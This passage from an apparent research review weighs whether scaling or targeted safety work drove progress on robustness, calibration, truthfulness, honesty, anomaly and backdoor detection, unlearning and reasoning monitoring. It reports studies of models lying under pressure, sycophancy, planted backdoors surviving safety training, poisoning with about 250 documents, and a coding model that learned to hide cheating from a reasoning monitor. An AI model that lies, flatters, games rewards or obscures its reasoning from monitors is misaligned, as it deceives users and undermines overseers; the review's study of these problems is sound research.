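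The spillover differs just as much. Longer reasoning is a capability technique, so its safety gain comes with a large capability gain. Classifiers add nothing to the main model's capability. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures but can make a model more useful for other tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 network to classify the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The undefended network reached 78.2% accuracy and the most strongly defended one 93.7%. Retraining the whole network shrank the advantage to about one point. Measuring spillover only by ImageNet accuracy would show a loss and miss this gain.

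All these gains are against particular attacks, and attackers adapt. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 list, said in a 2024 talk that researchers "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". The later results on reasoning and classifiers suggest this is too pessimistic for language models, but human attackers in OpenAI's experiment still needed only about 23 attempts on average to succeed at the model's highest reasoning level.

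## Did scaling make models better calibrated and more truthful?

Larger language models choose fewer common misconceptions on tests, mainly because they have more factual knowledge. Their stated confidence also matches their accuracy better, but mostly because their accuracy has risen towards confidence that was already high. On a test that separates lying from being wrong, models trained with more compute tend to score worse.

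All three properties belong to the monitoring pillar. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the people who oversee a model to know when to trust it and when to override it. They expected calibration to be harder on data unlike the training data, and they asked for models that attach a confidence to free-form answers as well as to a choice between labels.

### Two scores for confidence

Suppose a model gives each answer a confidence c between 0 and 1, and let a be the share of answers with that confidence that are correct. The model is perfectly calibrated if a = c at every level of confidence. The root mean squared (RMS) calibration error measures how far it is from this:

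RMS calibration error = √(average of (a − c)²)

The Brier score compares each confidence with the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Lower is better for both. Among the answers with confidence c, a share a are correct and contribute (1 − c)² each, while the others contribute c² each. Their average is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = a − 2ac + c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

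Averaging over all levels of confidence gives

Brier score = (RMS calibration error)² + average of a(1 − a)

The last term, called refinement, is small when the answers at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Three hypothetical models show how it affects the score.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Squared calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
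| 1 | 60% | Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 90% | Always 99% | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 60% | 90% on half the answers, 30% on the others, and right that often | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Model 2 has a much better Brier score than Model 1, even though Model 1 is calibrated and Model 2 is wrong ten times as often as its confidence implies. Model 1 isn't much use to an overseer either, since its confidence doesn't show which answers to override. Model 3 is no more accurate, but an overseer could check the answers it marks 30%. The Brier score reflects this advantage and the calibration error doesn't, but a good Brier score can hide overconfidence like Model 2's, so neither score is enough alone.

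Ren and colleagues correlated each score with accuracy on the same test, setting the sign so that a positive correlation means more accurate models score better.

| Models | Test | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models | MMLU | 95.5% | 20.1% |
| Base models | MMLU | 98.6% | 2.5% |
| Image models | ImageNet | 98.5% | 15.2% |

Part of the Brier correlation is arithmetic, because the Brier score includes a refinement term that is usually smaller for more accurate models. Ren and colleagues accept the score for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, but consider it highly misleading for comparing different models. A developer who reported a better Brier score for a bigger model could be presenting a gain in accuracy as a gain in calibration. By the RMS measure, more accurate models were hardly better calibrated.

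### What pretraining gives and fine-tuning takes away

RMS calibration error was also 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They measured confidence in free-form answers by asking a model the same question 50 times and grouping the replies by meaning. If 35 of the 50 replies name Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

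In more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration error didn't correlate with accuracy. So even small base models already had much of what the 2021 list asked for on free-form answers, at least on ordinary question-and-answer tests.

The reason lies in pretraining's penalty for a prediction, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives 70% to one that is right 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.696, and lowering the 70% to 60% would cut this to 0.673. Training tends to find such easy improvements, as long as the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing.

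Training on rewards has no such built-in penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model. The base version and a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the answers that raters preferred, was significantly miscalibrated. All three have 7 billion parameters, so model size can't explain the difference. The result fits the forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum that some common training techniques would damage calibration. Many people count training on preferences as alignment work, so progress on one pillar may have set back another.

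Two other results suggest that size alone does little to improve calibration. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examined whether base models' uncertainty stays realistic as they write longer texts, and found that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to scale to the power −0.10. At that rate, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times the scale. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compared three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on only the questions where their predictions agreed, so all three had the same accuracy, 54%. The Brier score got worse with each increase in size. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but holding accuracy fixed removes a confounder present in most of the other comparisons.

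### Confidence in words

Companies often don't reveal the probabilities inside their models, and asking a question 50 times is expensive. The simplest alternative is to have the model state its confidence with its answer. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested this with 11 open chat models. The table shows results for one family on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, without squaring.

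| Qwen2.5 model (parameters) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science: accuracy (%) | 33.7 | 66.5 | 75.0 | 87.9 | 91.8 |
| Science: calibration error (points) | 49.7 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| TruthfulQA: accuracy (%) | 22.4 | 42.9 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| TruthfulQA: calibration error (points) | 63.1 | 41.2 | 38.9 | 21.1 | 12.9 |

Larger models seem much better calibrated because they were right more often, not because they were more cautious. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both tests. Confidence hardly changed with size, so higher accuracy brought the two closer together. Harder questions would probably widen the gap between confidence and accuracy again, as the TruthfulQA rows suggest.

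Stated confidence was also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the best results, a randomly chosen right answer had only a 63% to 66% chance of having higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model got 89.2% of the science questions right, but its figure was 51%, barely better than chance, so an overseer who trusted its most confident answers would gain almost nothing.

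The same thing happens with much stronger models. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions with a public leaderboard that lists accuracy and RMS calibration error. The least accurate model has an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89 points, while the most accurate has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. Across the 53 models with both figures, the rank correlation between accuracy and good calibration is about 0.86.

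This is far above the 20.1% that Ren and colleagues found, although the measure is again RMS calibration error. Leaving out the refinement term takes accuracy out of the formula, but the result still depends on accuracy when nearly every model is overconfident. If confidence stays near 90%, the error is roughly 90% minus accuracy. The leaderboard fits this pattern, since its figures imply an average confidence of at most 92% for the weakest model and 94% for the most accurate one.

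Some of the fall in calibration error may also come from how the questions were chosen. Contributors could submit a question for human review only if leading models of the time had failed it or, if it was multiple-choice, had done no better than chance. Even a well-calibrated model will look overconfident on questions selected because it got them wrong. But newer models were not used to select the questions.

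Accuracy explains only part of a model's calibration error, though. Two models on the leaderboard both have an accuracy of about 46.5%, but one has a calibration error of 20 points and the other 51. The better-calibrated model's average confidence can't have been above 67%. The difference must come from how its developer trained or configured it.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private questions. Some of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They concluded that larger models and longer reasoning both improve calibration, but they based this on the Brier score. Calibration error gives a less tidy picture.

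| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (larger) | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (smaller) | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |

Opus 4.5 has the better Brier score, but Sonnet 4.5 is better calibrated, by a margin well beyond the variation between runs. GPT-5's calibration errors at the three reasoning levels are too close to tell apart. Across all 15 models, though, more accurate models are usually better calibrated, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between accuracy and low calibration error. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had the lowest calibration error, 0.053.

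Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence. Ordinary models also improved after seeing three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning, so the gain seems to come from the reasoning itself. But *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes systematic overconfidence in models trained by rewarding checkable answers, the standard method for reasoning models. Both findings can be true if reasoning reduces overconfidence without removing it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning harms calibration on mathematics, but they measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed. On school maths problems, a base model was underconfident because its most common answer was almost always right but appeared in too few of the samples.

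### Repairing calibration

Developers can correct much of the error without changing the model. In Shen's experiments, a method called Platt scaling used 200 questions with known answers to fit two numbers, m and b, in

corrected confidence = σ(m × logit(c) + b)

where logit(c) = log(c/(1 − c)) and σ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. For a Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters, this reduced the calibration error on science questions from 68.7 points to 3.0. A simpler method without b got only to 26.2, because it can't bring a confidence above 50% down below 50%, and this model was right only a quarter of the time.

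Platt scaling doesn't change a model's answers, so it has no capability spillover. It also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't help an overseer separate good answers from bad ones. Shen then looked for a confidence threshold above which a model could answer unsupervised, with a statistical guarantee of at most 20% errors. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a threshold, and none had one when the limit was 10%.

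Training can also change the order. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training turned most of a model's confident errors into low-confidence ones without reducing its reasoning accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first trains a model to use a wide range of confidence values, then applies reinforcement learning. This improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers across 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* instead makes a model learn more from answers where confidence and outcome disagree most. It reports the best accuracy and calibration among the methods it compared, so its method may have some capability spillover.

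Scaling deserves most of the credit for progress on calibration, if progress means lower errors for stated confidence on existing tests. Most of that gain comes from higher accuracy, so the capability spillover is very large. The evidence doesn't show that scaling has made models better at recognising unfamiliar questions that they will get wrong, which was the harder part of the problem on the 2021 list. Targeted methods clearly work in the laboratory. They may also explain unusually well-calibrated models, such as the one with the 20-point error, but developers rarely disclose whether they train for calibration.

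### Why the TruthfulQA trend reversed

On truthfulness, the 2021 list warned that language models "generate more misconceptions as they become larger". It cited TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about which people often hold false beliefs. Lin, Hilton and Evans, who created the test, had found that the largest models of the time were generally the least truthful.

Three years later, Ren and colleagues found the opposite. Scores on TruthfulQA had an 81.2% correlation with general capabilities among chat models and a 69.7% correlation among base models. Among chat models, the scores also had an 83.1% correlation with training compute. The correlations for chat models are about as high as the correlation between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT.

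The scoring may explain the reversal. Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version, and recognising the true answer in a list is easier than writing an answer without stating a falsehood. But Lin and colleagues had seen larger models do worse in both formats, so the format alone can't explain it. Shen also found that the correct option always came first in the version used in that study, so a program that always answered "A" would have scored 100%. This flaw affects only tests where the model replies with a letter. Shen shuffled the options before testing, which cut that program's score to 24.8%, and accuracy still rose steadily with size in all three model families.

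Safety training probably also helped teach models to avoid misconceptions, since TruthfulQA scores rise somewhat more steeply with capability among chat models than among base models (slopes of 38.2 and 30.8). The slopes come from different panels, so they are only roughly comparable. But the high correlation among base models shows that the trend doesn't depend on safety fine-tuning.

That leaves the models' general knowledge. The smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 22.4%, below the roughly 26% expected from guessing, so the misconceptions misled it. The version with 14 billion parameters scored 78.5%. It has a twelfth as many parameters as the largest GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues tested, but it trained on so much more text that, by the usual formula, it had about five times the training compute. Plausibly, a weak model learns the popular answer, while a stronger one also learns that the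 popular answer is wrong. Some of the rise may instead come from newer models having been trained on TruthfulQA's questions, which have been public since 2021.

Scaling therefore accounts for most of the progress on truthfulness, as measured by TruthfulQA. The warning in the 2021 list was right about the models of its day but wrong about later ones. The spillover into capabilities is again very large, since a model that knows more facts is more capable.

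### Truthfulness and honesty

A model is truthful if its statements match the world, and honest if they match its beliefs. TruthfulQA can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the right answer from one that knows it but gives a wrong one.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that can. Several of them, including first author Richard Ren, had also worked on the 2024 study of safetywashing. They treat a belief as an answer that a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, which avoids the question of whether models have beliefs in the human sense. Each of the 1,500 examples works in three steps:

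1. The researchers give the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie, such as a request to write a press statement for an employer with something to hide.
2. Separately, they ask it about the same fact three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check that its answers are consistent.
3. Another language model works out what each reply asserts. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. Evasive replies and cases without a consistent belief don't.

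The examples cover six situations, described in a later paper, *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). They include fabricating statistics, continuing a draft that contains falsehoods, and sticking to an earlier lie. Manual checks agreed with the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies matched the verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

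Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with the accuracy of beliefs and −59.9% with honesty. By the approximation used earlier, the honesty figure is compatible with a true correlation between about −80% and −28%. The negative trend within this group is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though models from the same developer aren't fully independent.

The score may exaggerate how much less honest larger models are, because a model without a consistent belief can't be counted as lying. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 50% of the examples and lies in half of those, which gives a lying rate of 25%. A large model with consistent beliefs on 90% of the examples that lies in 45% of those has a rate of 40.5%, even though it lies slightly less often when it has a consistent belief. Ren and colleagues' MASK paper reports that larger models pass the consistency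 checks more often, so this probably accounts for part of the −59.9%, but the result still isn't evidence that scaling makes models honest.

Lying rates also varied widely between leading models.

| Model | Share of examples with a lie |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, so pretraining can't explain the 11-point gap between them. The MASK paper attributes differences in honesty largely to design decisions and fine-tuning. These aren't necessarily safety work, since DeepSeek trained R1 mainly to reason.

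Targeted methods have made a given model somewhat more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. A second method compared each model's internal activity under honest and dishonest instructions, then trained a small add-on to shift it towards the honest pattern, which added 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively. Neither method stopped the models from lying, and both models were old and small by 2025.

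This evidence doesn't support crediting scaling with any improvement in honesty. The verdict on honesty is otherwise "cannot be told", because the MASK paper compares models by training compute, not release date, and so doesn't show whether released models have become more honest since 2021. Scores for newer models could reveal a change, but not its cause. The two methods probably have little effect on general capabilities, since neither teaches a model new facts, but ruling out a loss of capability from the add-on would require a round of general tests.

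## Who gets the credit for detecting anomalies, backdoors and hazardous capabilities?

Dedicated detectors and general pretraining have both made anomalies easier to detect. Progress against backdoors and dangerous knowledge depends on targeted work, because larger models are no harder to poison and know more about weapons. General training produced readable reasoning, which lets an overseer follow how a model reaches its answer. OpenAI reports that this readability is now declining.

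Ren and colleagues left anomaly detection, backdoors and transparency out of their 2024 study because these areas had no well-established benchmarks, so there are no correlations between capabilities and performance in these areas to start from. But other researchers have tested many detectors on one model, and one detector on models of several sizes. Both kinds of experiment are better evidence of what improves detection than a correlation across released models.

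### Detectors compared on one network

An anomaly detector scores how unusual each input looks and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually report its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unusual input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods for detecting anomalies in image classification ("OOD" means "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data). They ran the detectors on the same network and tuned them on images separate from the test images, whereas some earlier papers had tuned detectors on the test itself. The table shows results for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. "Near" anomalies are unfamiliar objects that are hard for detectors to tell from familiar ones, and "far" anomalies, such as close-ups of textures, are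 easier to detect.

| Detector | Near anomalies (AUROC, %) | Far anomalies (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP (2017) | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ReAct (2021) | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH (2023) | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| ASH, on a network trained with AugMix | 82.2 | 96.1 |

MSP, which Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed, flags a picture if the classifier's highest probability is low. ReAct and ASH adjust the network's internal activity before computing a score. The classifier's accuracy is 76.2% with each of the three, so the later detectors' gains involve no capability spillover. ASH closes 71% of the gap between MSP and a perfect score on far anomalies, but only 9% on near ones. AugMix, which Hendrycks and others designed for robustness, trains the classifier on altered pictures and helps more with near anomalies. It also raises accuracy to 77.6%, so a little of that gain may be spillover.

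These gains don't carry over reliably to other data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, ASH scores 75.3% on near anomalies, while the much older MSP scores 88.0%. Outlier exposure trains the network on examples of unusual pictures. It did very well on near anomalies for the similar CIFAR-100 set, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its training examples resembled one of the test sets. The goal in the 2021 list was detectors that work on anomalies nobody has seen before.

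False alarms also remain a problem. When Zhang and colleagues counted blurred or restyled pictures of familiar objects as normal, MSP's score on near anomalies fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Even a much better detector could tire its operators with false alarms. If one input in a thousand is dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of the dangerous inputs but wrongly flags 5% of the others, only about one alarm in 54 is real.

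### What pretraining adds

Zhang and colleagues also compared two networks of the same design and size. One was trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures. The other, Meta's DINOv2, was pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled pictures, and only its final layer was trained on ImageNet. DINOv2 did clearly better on every detection test. This gain counts as general scaling, even though the network was no larger, because DINOv2's pretraining wasn't aimed at anomaly detection.

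Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, varied the size as well. They left each pretrained network unchanged and used a simple detector:

anomaly score = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of numbers the network produces for a picture, and μ is the average of these lists for normal pictures. The score is the squared distance between z and μ, adjusted by Σ for how much normal pictures vary in each direction, so a picture that differs from the average in a direction in which normal pictures vary little gets a high score. The researchers compared this method with ReSCOPED, a more elaborate detector that trains a small extra network. The table shows results on near anomalies for three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

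| DINOv3 size | Simple detector (AUROC, %) | ReSCOPED (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| Base | 79.7 | 83.4 |
| Large | 88.7 | 88.2 |

Going from the small network to the large one added 18 points to the simple detector's score. Choosing the better detector added 9 points on the small network and half a point on the large one.

But the 18 points overstate how much scaling has improved the best available detection. On the same kind of test in OpenOOD, MSP scored 83.3% with a small network trained on labelled pictures. Barkley's detectors don't use labels, and only the large DINOv3 network clearly beats that score, by about 5 points.

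A larger model doesn't always help with language either. In one test, a detector has to spot requests that a digital assistant has no category for. The simple detector improved from 79.1% with BERT, a language model from 2018, to 90.3% with the much larger Qwen3-4B. But on a test of telling film reviews from other kinds of text, the score fell from 96.5% with BERT to 95.1% with Qwen3-4B.

A more accurate image classifier is not necessarily better at detecting unusual images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different techniques. The overall rank correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.04. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard version, then declined slightly. Some of the techniques that raise accuracy compress the network's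 internal representations, which makes normal and unusual images harder to separate.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that accuracy and detection generally rise together across 54 models, but those models differed in design and pretraining data. Both results make sense if broader data and larger networks improve both accuracy and detection, while training tricks often improve only accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues also attribute 21% of the variation in detection scores to the particular pairing of detector and network. A developer who retrains a network may therefore have to choose its detector again.

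Pretraining may help partly because it makes the test objects familiar to the network. Many "unfamiliar" objects in these tests come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that developers often use for pretraining. A network that has already seen an object can easily tell that it doesn't belong to ImageNet's thousand categories, but this is weak evidence that the network would detect an event that is new to it.

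Safety research and scaling both get credit for progress in anomaly detection. Targeted methods produced most of the gain on far anomalies, while pretraining has probably helped more with near ones.

### Detecting misuse

Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted detectors to flag new kinds of misuse, since malicious users have a reason to try strategies that nobody is looking for. For language models, much of this capability now comes from general models. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested five commercial misuse detectors on eleven categories of harm and three families of jailbreaks. General models with a very simple prompt consistently did better than them, and none of the five was good enough for high-stakes use.

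*BELLS-O* (2026) narrows this conclusion. In ordinary content moderation, where the categories of harm are stable, specialised classifiers detect as much as general models and respond faster. When users disguise their requests, only general models achieve a high detection rate with tolerably few false alarms, but they are slower and cost more. However, two dedicated detectors perform best against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

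Scaling therefore deserves most of the credit for spotting disguised requests, and targeted work deserves most of it for fast moderation and for spotting injected instructions. But the general models' advantage may come partly from safety training, where they learn which requests developers consider harmful.

### Backdoors

Hendrycks and colleagues feared that backdoors would become easier to plant as developers trained models on unchecked text and images from the web, where anyone can upload poisoned examples. They proposed a continuing contest between researchers who plant backdoors and researchers who look for them.

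Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that larger models were no harder to poison. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, poisoning the largest model would have taken over 5,000 documents. These models are small by 2026 standards and the backdoor was harmless, so the result may not hold for every attack.

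Backdoors may also be harder to remove from larger models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and then gave the models standard safety training. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models.

Better detection has come from methods designed for it. Later in 2024, Anthropic showed that a simple test of these models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they would misbehave. But Anthropic had built the backdoors itself, and a real attacker's might leave different traces. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets a model to repeat memorised text, then searches that text for phrases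 that produce suspicious patterns inside the model. Scanning doesn't change the model, so it has no capability spillover.

Larger language models generally memorise more of their training data, so growth could conceivably help this scanner. That is speculation, and the evidence so far mostly suggests that size helps the attacker. Any improvement in detecting backdoors is due mainly to targeted work. But no standard test has been used to track attacks and detectors together since 2021, so we cannot tell whether the problem has become smaller.

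### Looking inside larger models

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has also advanced mainly through new methods. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to describe a model's internal activity as a short list of features, many of which people can recognise (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). Larger models needed larger autoencoders for an equally accurate description. When the researchers replaced part of GPT-4's activity with their best reconstruction, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the compute, so the description was still missing a lot.

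Scaling helps with some of the work. In 2023, OpenAI had language models write explanations of what individual units inside other models respond to. Stronger models wrote better explanations, but the explanations got worse as the model being explained got larger.

### Dangerous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the test of weapons-related knowledge mentioned earlier, has multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Ren and colleagues count less knowledge as safer, so WMDP has some of the strongest negative correlations in their study.

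| WMDP subject | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| Cyber | −86.0% | −85.7% |

Without the reversed scoring, these would be typical correlations for a capability benchmark. The questions draw on biology, chemistry and programming that models learn in pretraining, and a model that learns more of these subjects also learns more of their dangerous parts. A better score must therefore come from removing the dangerous knowledge or from safeguards that keep the model from using it, unless the developer has damaged the model.

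As shash42 pointed out, removing this knowledge from even a few new models could turn the correlation positive. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, answer 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% and 75% of the questions correctly. The correlation between capability and safety is −1. If unlearning lowers the two strongest models' scores to 28% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, the correlation becomes +0.6, even though scaling would still add dangerous knowledge. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking benchmarks as developers adopt new training techniques, which would catch such a reversal.

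Unlearning can produce a large gain on a fixed model. Li and colleagues, who created WMDP in 2024, applied their own unlearning method to a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from about 64% to 31%, while its MMLU score fell by only one point.

The gain doesn't last if someone can retrain the model. The 2021 list warned that a "forgotten" capability might only be hidden or partly removed, and other researchers soon recovered most of the knowledge from models unlearned in this way with a little further training. Leaving the knowledge out from the start works better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained with and without filtering dangerous biology out of the training text. The filtered models did about as well in other subjects and resisted retraining for much longer than unlearned models. But they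 could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering doesn't replace other safeguards.

Safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that block jailbreaks, leave hazardous knowledge in the model. They can reduce misuse without changing a WMDP score measured on the model alone, but they don't protect a model whose parameters anyone can download.

The rating for dangerous knowledge in released models is "no gain or worse", and the gains in the laboratory come from targeted work. Leading developers now test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, as recommended in the 2021 list. These tests cover offensive cyber skill, which has grown along with general ability. Scaling creates the need for the tests, but running them is separate work that developers have to do.

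### Reasoning that people can read

The 2021 list also included the concern that advanced models might learn to hide what they were doing from their monitors. Developers later trained models to reason at length, and the models wrote much of that reasoning in ordinary language, which gave overseers something new to monitor.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested how useful it is to monitor the reasoning of a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. A second model caught about 95% of the cheating when it read this reasoning, compared with about 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the first model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A safety method that targets a model's reasoning can therefore remove the advantage of monitoring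 it.

Different kinds of scaling also have different effects on readability. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2025) found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, and that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's ability while being easier to monitor.

The verdict for the original gain is "mainly scaling", in the broad sense that includes general-purpose training. However, OpenAI reports in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that its models' reasoning is becoming less readable. Developers who want to keep reasoning readable may have to choose smaller models that reason for longer, and pay for the extra computing power.

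## Did alignment research or general training make models behave better?

Models have become better at judging what people value mainly because they have become more capable. Whether they act on those values depends much more on how developers train them. Targeted training clearly reduces many common kinds of misbehaviour, but proxy gaming persists in the most capable coding agents and may be getting worse.

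The 2021 list treated knowing human values and acting on them as separate problems. If they are separate, scaling up a model could improve its moral knowledge without changing how it behaves.

### Moral knowledge and human preferences

In the 2024 study, Ren and colleagues found very different correlations for the two problems. A higher score is better or safer on every test in the table, and all the figures are for chat models.

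| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in a conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | People's votes between two anonymous answers | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
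| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm to others in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |

Scores on ETHICS, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Steinhardt helped create in 2020, correlate with the capabilities score about as strongly as scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, for which the average correlation is 83%. This is plausible because the pretraining text from which a model learns medicine and law also contains many moral judgements. Safety fine-tuning is an unlikely explanation, since Ren and colleagues report that their results are generally similar for base models, which have not been fine-tuned.

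The verdict on value knowledge is therefore "mainly scaling", and the capability spillover is very large. This verdict covers only moral judgements on which most people agree. The verdict on value clarification is "cannot be told", because a test like ETHICS can't measure how well models reason about open ethical questions.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena) are common tests of alignment with human preferences. People prefer answers that are correct and well written, so smarter models tend to score higher on both. MT-Bench has a capabilities correlation of 64.2% even among base models, and some of the best base models beat many chat models on it. Ren and colleagues list several arguments against alignment research, including that such tests mostly cover what businesses want, such as good summaries and working code. A developer can raise these scores without making a model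 less likely to do harm.

GPQA and QuALITY are in the table because researchers have used them to study scalable oversight, but a model's own accuracy on these questions doesn't show how well anyone could supervise it. A better measure would be

oversight gain = judge's accuracy with the method − judge's accuracy without it

where the judge knows less than the model. Khan and colleagues measured this in 2024 with questions from QuALITY. Two language models that had read the passage argued for different answers, and a judge who hadn't read it had to choose. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. The method of supervision produced this 28-point gain, although training the debaters to be more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. The same questions can therefore measure general capability or oversight, depending on whose answers the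 researchers score.

### From knowledge to conduct

A sycophantic model agrees with its user instead of giving the answer it otherwise would. By the approximation used earlier for 26 models, −66.8% is compatible with a true correlation between about −84% and −38%, so more capable chat models in this panel did tend to be more sycophantic. The correlation among base models is almost the same, at −65.6%. Fine-tuning therefore can't be the only cause, and scaling alone seems to make this problem worse.

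MACHIAVELLI is weaker evidence. Its scores differ little between models, and the two versions of the 2024 study give its correlation opposite signs.

Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge measure capability and tests of propensity, or how a model tends to behave, measure safety. But they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each test's correlation with capability. The warning is sensible because a propensity test can also depend on skill. AgentHarm, for example, scores a failed attempt the same as a refusal.

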